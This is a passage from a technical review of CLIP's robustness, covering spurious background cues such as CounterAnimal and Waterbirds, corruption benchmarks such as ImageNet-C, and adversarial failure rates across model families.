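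Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is biased towards CLIP. They wanted to find the misleading clues that CLIP in particular had learned, and their evidence for these is good, because backgrounds chosen with one CLIP model also lowered the accuracy of CLIP models with other encoders and other training data, including OpenAI's. A neutral comparison of the two families would require choosing the backgrounds without running models from either, for example by counting how often each animal appears on each background in the training sets.

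Wang, Lin and colleagues also prove that training with captions doesn't guarantee protection from misleading backgrounds. Xue and colleagues' example of cows on grass shows why the two theories don't conflict. In that example, the background and the animal are equally strong features, and a contrastive model gives a cow on sand a score of $2 - 1 = 1$, which is the correct answer. If the background is 1.5 times as strong, it counts more heavily both in training and in the test picture, so the score becomes $2 - 1.5 \times 1.5 = -0.25$ and the model answers "camel". Their theorem, by Wang, Lin and colleagues, covers backgrounds at least this strong, with the same variation among the animals. Captions can therefore help when the background is a moderate clue but fail when it dominates the picture.

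In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each of nine classes usually had its own background colour, then tested it with the colours changed. Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss, which matches pictures to captions, gave no notable advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, even when the captions named the colour.

### Whether backgrounds cause the drop

Animals on different backgrounds may also differ in pose, size and distance from the camera. For example, a flamingo in the sky is flying, while one in water is usually standing. CounterAnimal's hard photographs could be hard because of these differences rather than the backgrounds.

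*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this with OCCAM, which isolates the object before classifying it. For two strong CLIP models trained on filtered data, the gap between the groups was almost the same with and without OCCAM, at about 10 and 6 points. Reliance on backgrounds therefore can't be the only cause of the gap.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) grouped similar patches of each picture, hid each group in turn from a CLIP ViT-B/16, and measured how much the picture's similarity to the predicted class fell. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the most important patches were mostly background. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, and the background-driven proportions were 6.2% and 7.3%. Whether these are proportions of the photographs or of the mistakes, background-driven mistakes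 account for less than two points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. In about 60% of the mistakes, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This probably understates the effect of backgrounds. A model may base its answer mostly on the spotted coat but use the grass in the background to choose between two spotted cats. If it chose the wrong cat, the mistake would count as object-driven.

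Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes against 20 backgrounds, from beaches to kitchens. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by an average of 23.8 points, though some classes hardly changed and others lost more than 50. Imperfect editing could account for part of the drop. Without results for ImageNet models, the test also doesn't show whether CLIP does better or worse than they do.

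### Other tests of misleading clues

CLIP also relies on backgrounds in Waterbirds, a set of pictures that show land birds and water birds against both land and water backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water and 70.1% on land. For land birds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, removed the background from such pictures and discarded half of the remaining patches. Accuracy on the worst combination of object and background rose by a relative 25.6% on Waterbirds and 82.5% on a similar set of cars, so the backgrounds had evidently been misleading the model. On a set where the backgrounds had been swapped at random, masking reduced this accuracy by 70%.

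Zawish and Davy also report that background patches in Waterbirds match the text "a photo of a bird" better than the bird does. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, for these datasets, they label the group of patches least similar to the text as the object, which nearly guarantees that the background will score higher.

CLIP also does well on some other tests. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers to misleading visual clues for ImageNet's classes, including 50 that earlier researchers had identified. It did worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with text inside pictures. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on pictures with and without a class's usual misleading clues. In that comparison, fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels considerably reduced its effective robustness, as it had in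 OpenAI's study.

CLIP tends to do well when researchers test it with misleading clues found in ImageNet, but less well when they look for clues that mislead CLIP. Both CLIP and standard ImageNet models seem to learn shortcuts from their own training data.

### Computer-made corruptions

CLIP's lead is also much less clear on photographs altered by computer. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested six of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models on the seven natural shifts OpenAI had used and on several synthetic ones. On the natural shifts, every CLIP model had higher effective robustness than standard models. A CLIP ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of renditions correctly and a standard ResNet-50 35.1%, although the CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy was 16 points lower.

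The main synthetic test was ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five strengths.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Share of accuracy kept | Odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 51% | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9 | 26.7 | 45% | 4.1 |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84.2 | 60.1 | 71% | 3.5 |
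| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 68.4 | 43.9 | 64% | 2.8 |

Wang, Jia and colleagues conclude that CLIP is less robust than standard models to these corruptions. However, the CLIP models were already about 16 points less accurate on clean photographs. Under corruption, they keep a smaller share of their accuracy than the standard models, but their odds of a correct answer fall by a smaller factor. The two measures disagree in the same way for the other two pairs of models. These results suggest that CLIP has no clear advantage or disadvantage in robustness to corruption, in contrast to its large lead on renditions.

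The contrast also appears with artistic styles. On Stylized-ImageNet, which gives photographs painted textures, the CLIP ResNet-50 scored 12.7% and the standard ResNet-50 scored 20.2%. CLIP's accuracy on real artworks evidently carries over poorly to these images. If that accuracy came from a general reliance on shape instead of texture, CLIP should have scored higher here.

Wang, Jia and colleagues suspect that copies of test pictures in CLIP's training data partly explain its lead on natural shifts. When they removed test pictures similar to ones in a public Flickr collection, accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on Stylized-ImageNet. But the removed pictures may have been easier or harder than the rest, and the counts for LAION suggest that exact copies can add only a few points.

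CLIP models also did worse on average when someone deliberately altered a picture to cause a mistake. They were especially vulnerable to misleading text placed in the picture.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models on six kinds of change: random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, added objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Rendition. They measured how often a change made a model misclassify a picture it had classified correctly, which partly adjusts for differences in accuracy on unaltered images. This failure rate averaged 27.9% for contrastive models, which include CLIP and SigLIP, 28.4% for models trained on images alone, and 34.3% for models trained on labels.

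This gives contrastive models a modest lead over label-trained ones, but the average includes renditions, on which CLIP was already known to do well. Models with larger training sets tended to fail less often, but most CLIP models failed more often than the size of their training set predicted. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the cause is the poor quality of web captions and images. The largest DINOv2 model, which learned its features without captions from a curated collection of images, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on roughly 155 times as many images came close. Model size is a confounder, since a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 13.4-point lower failure rate, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data.
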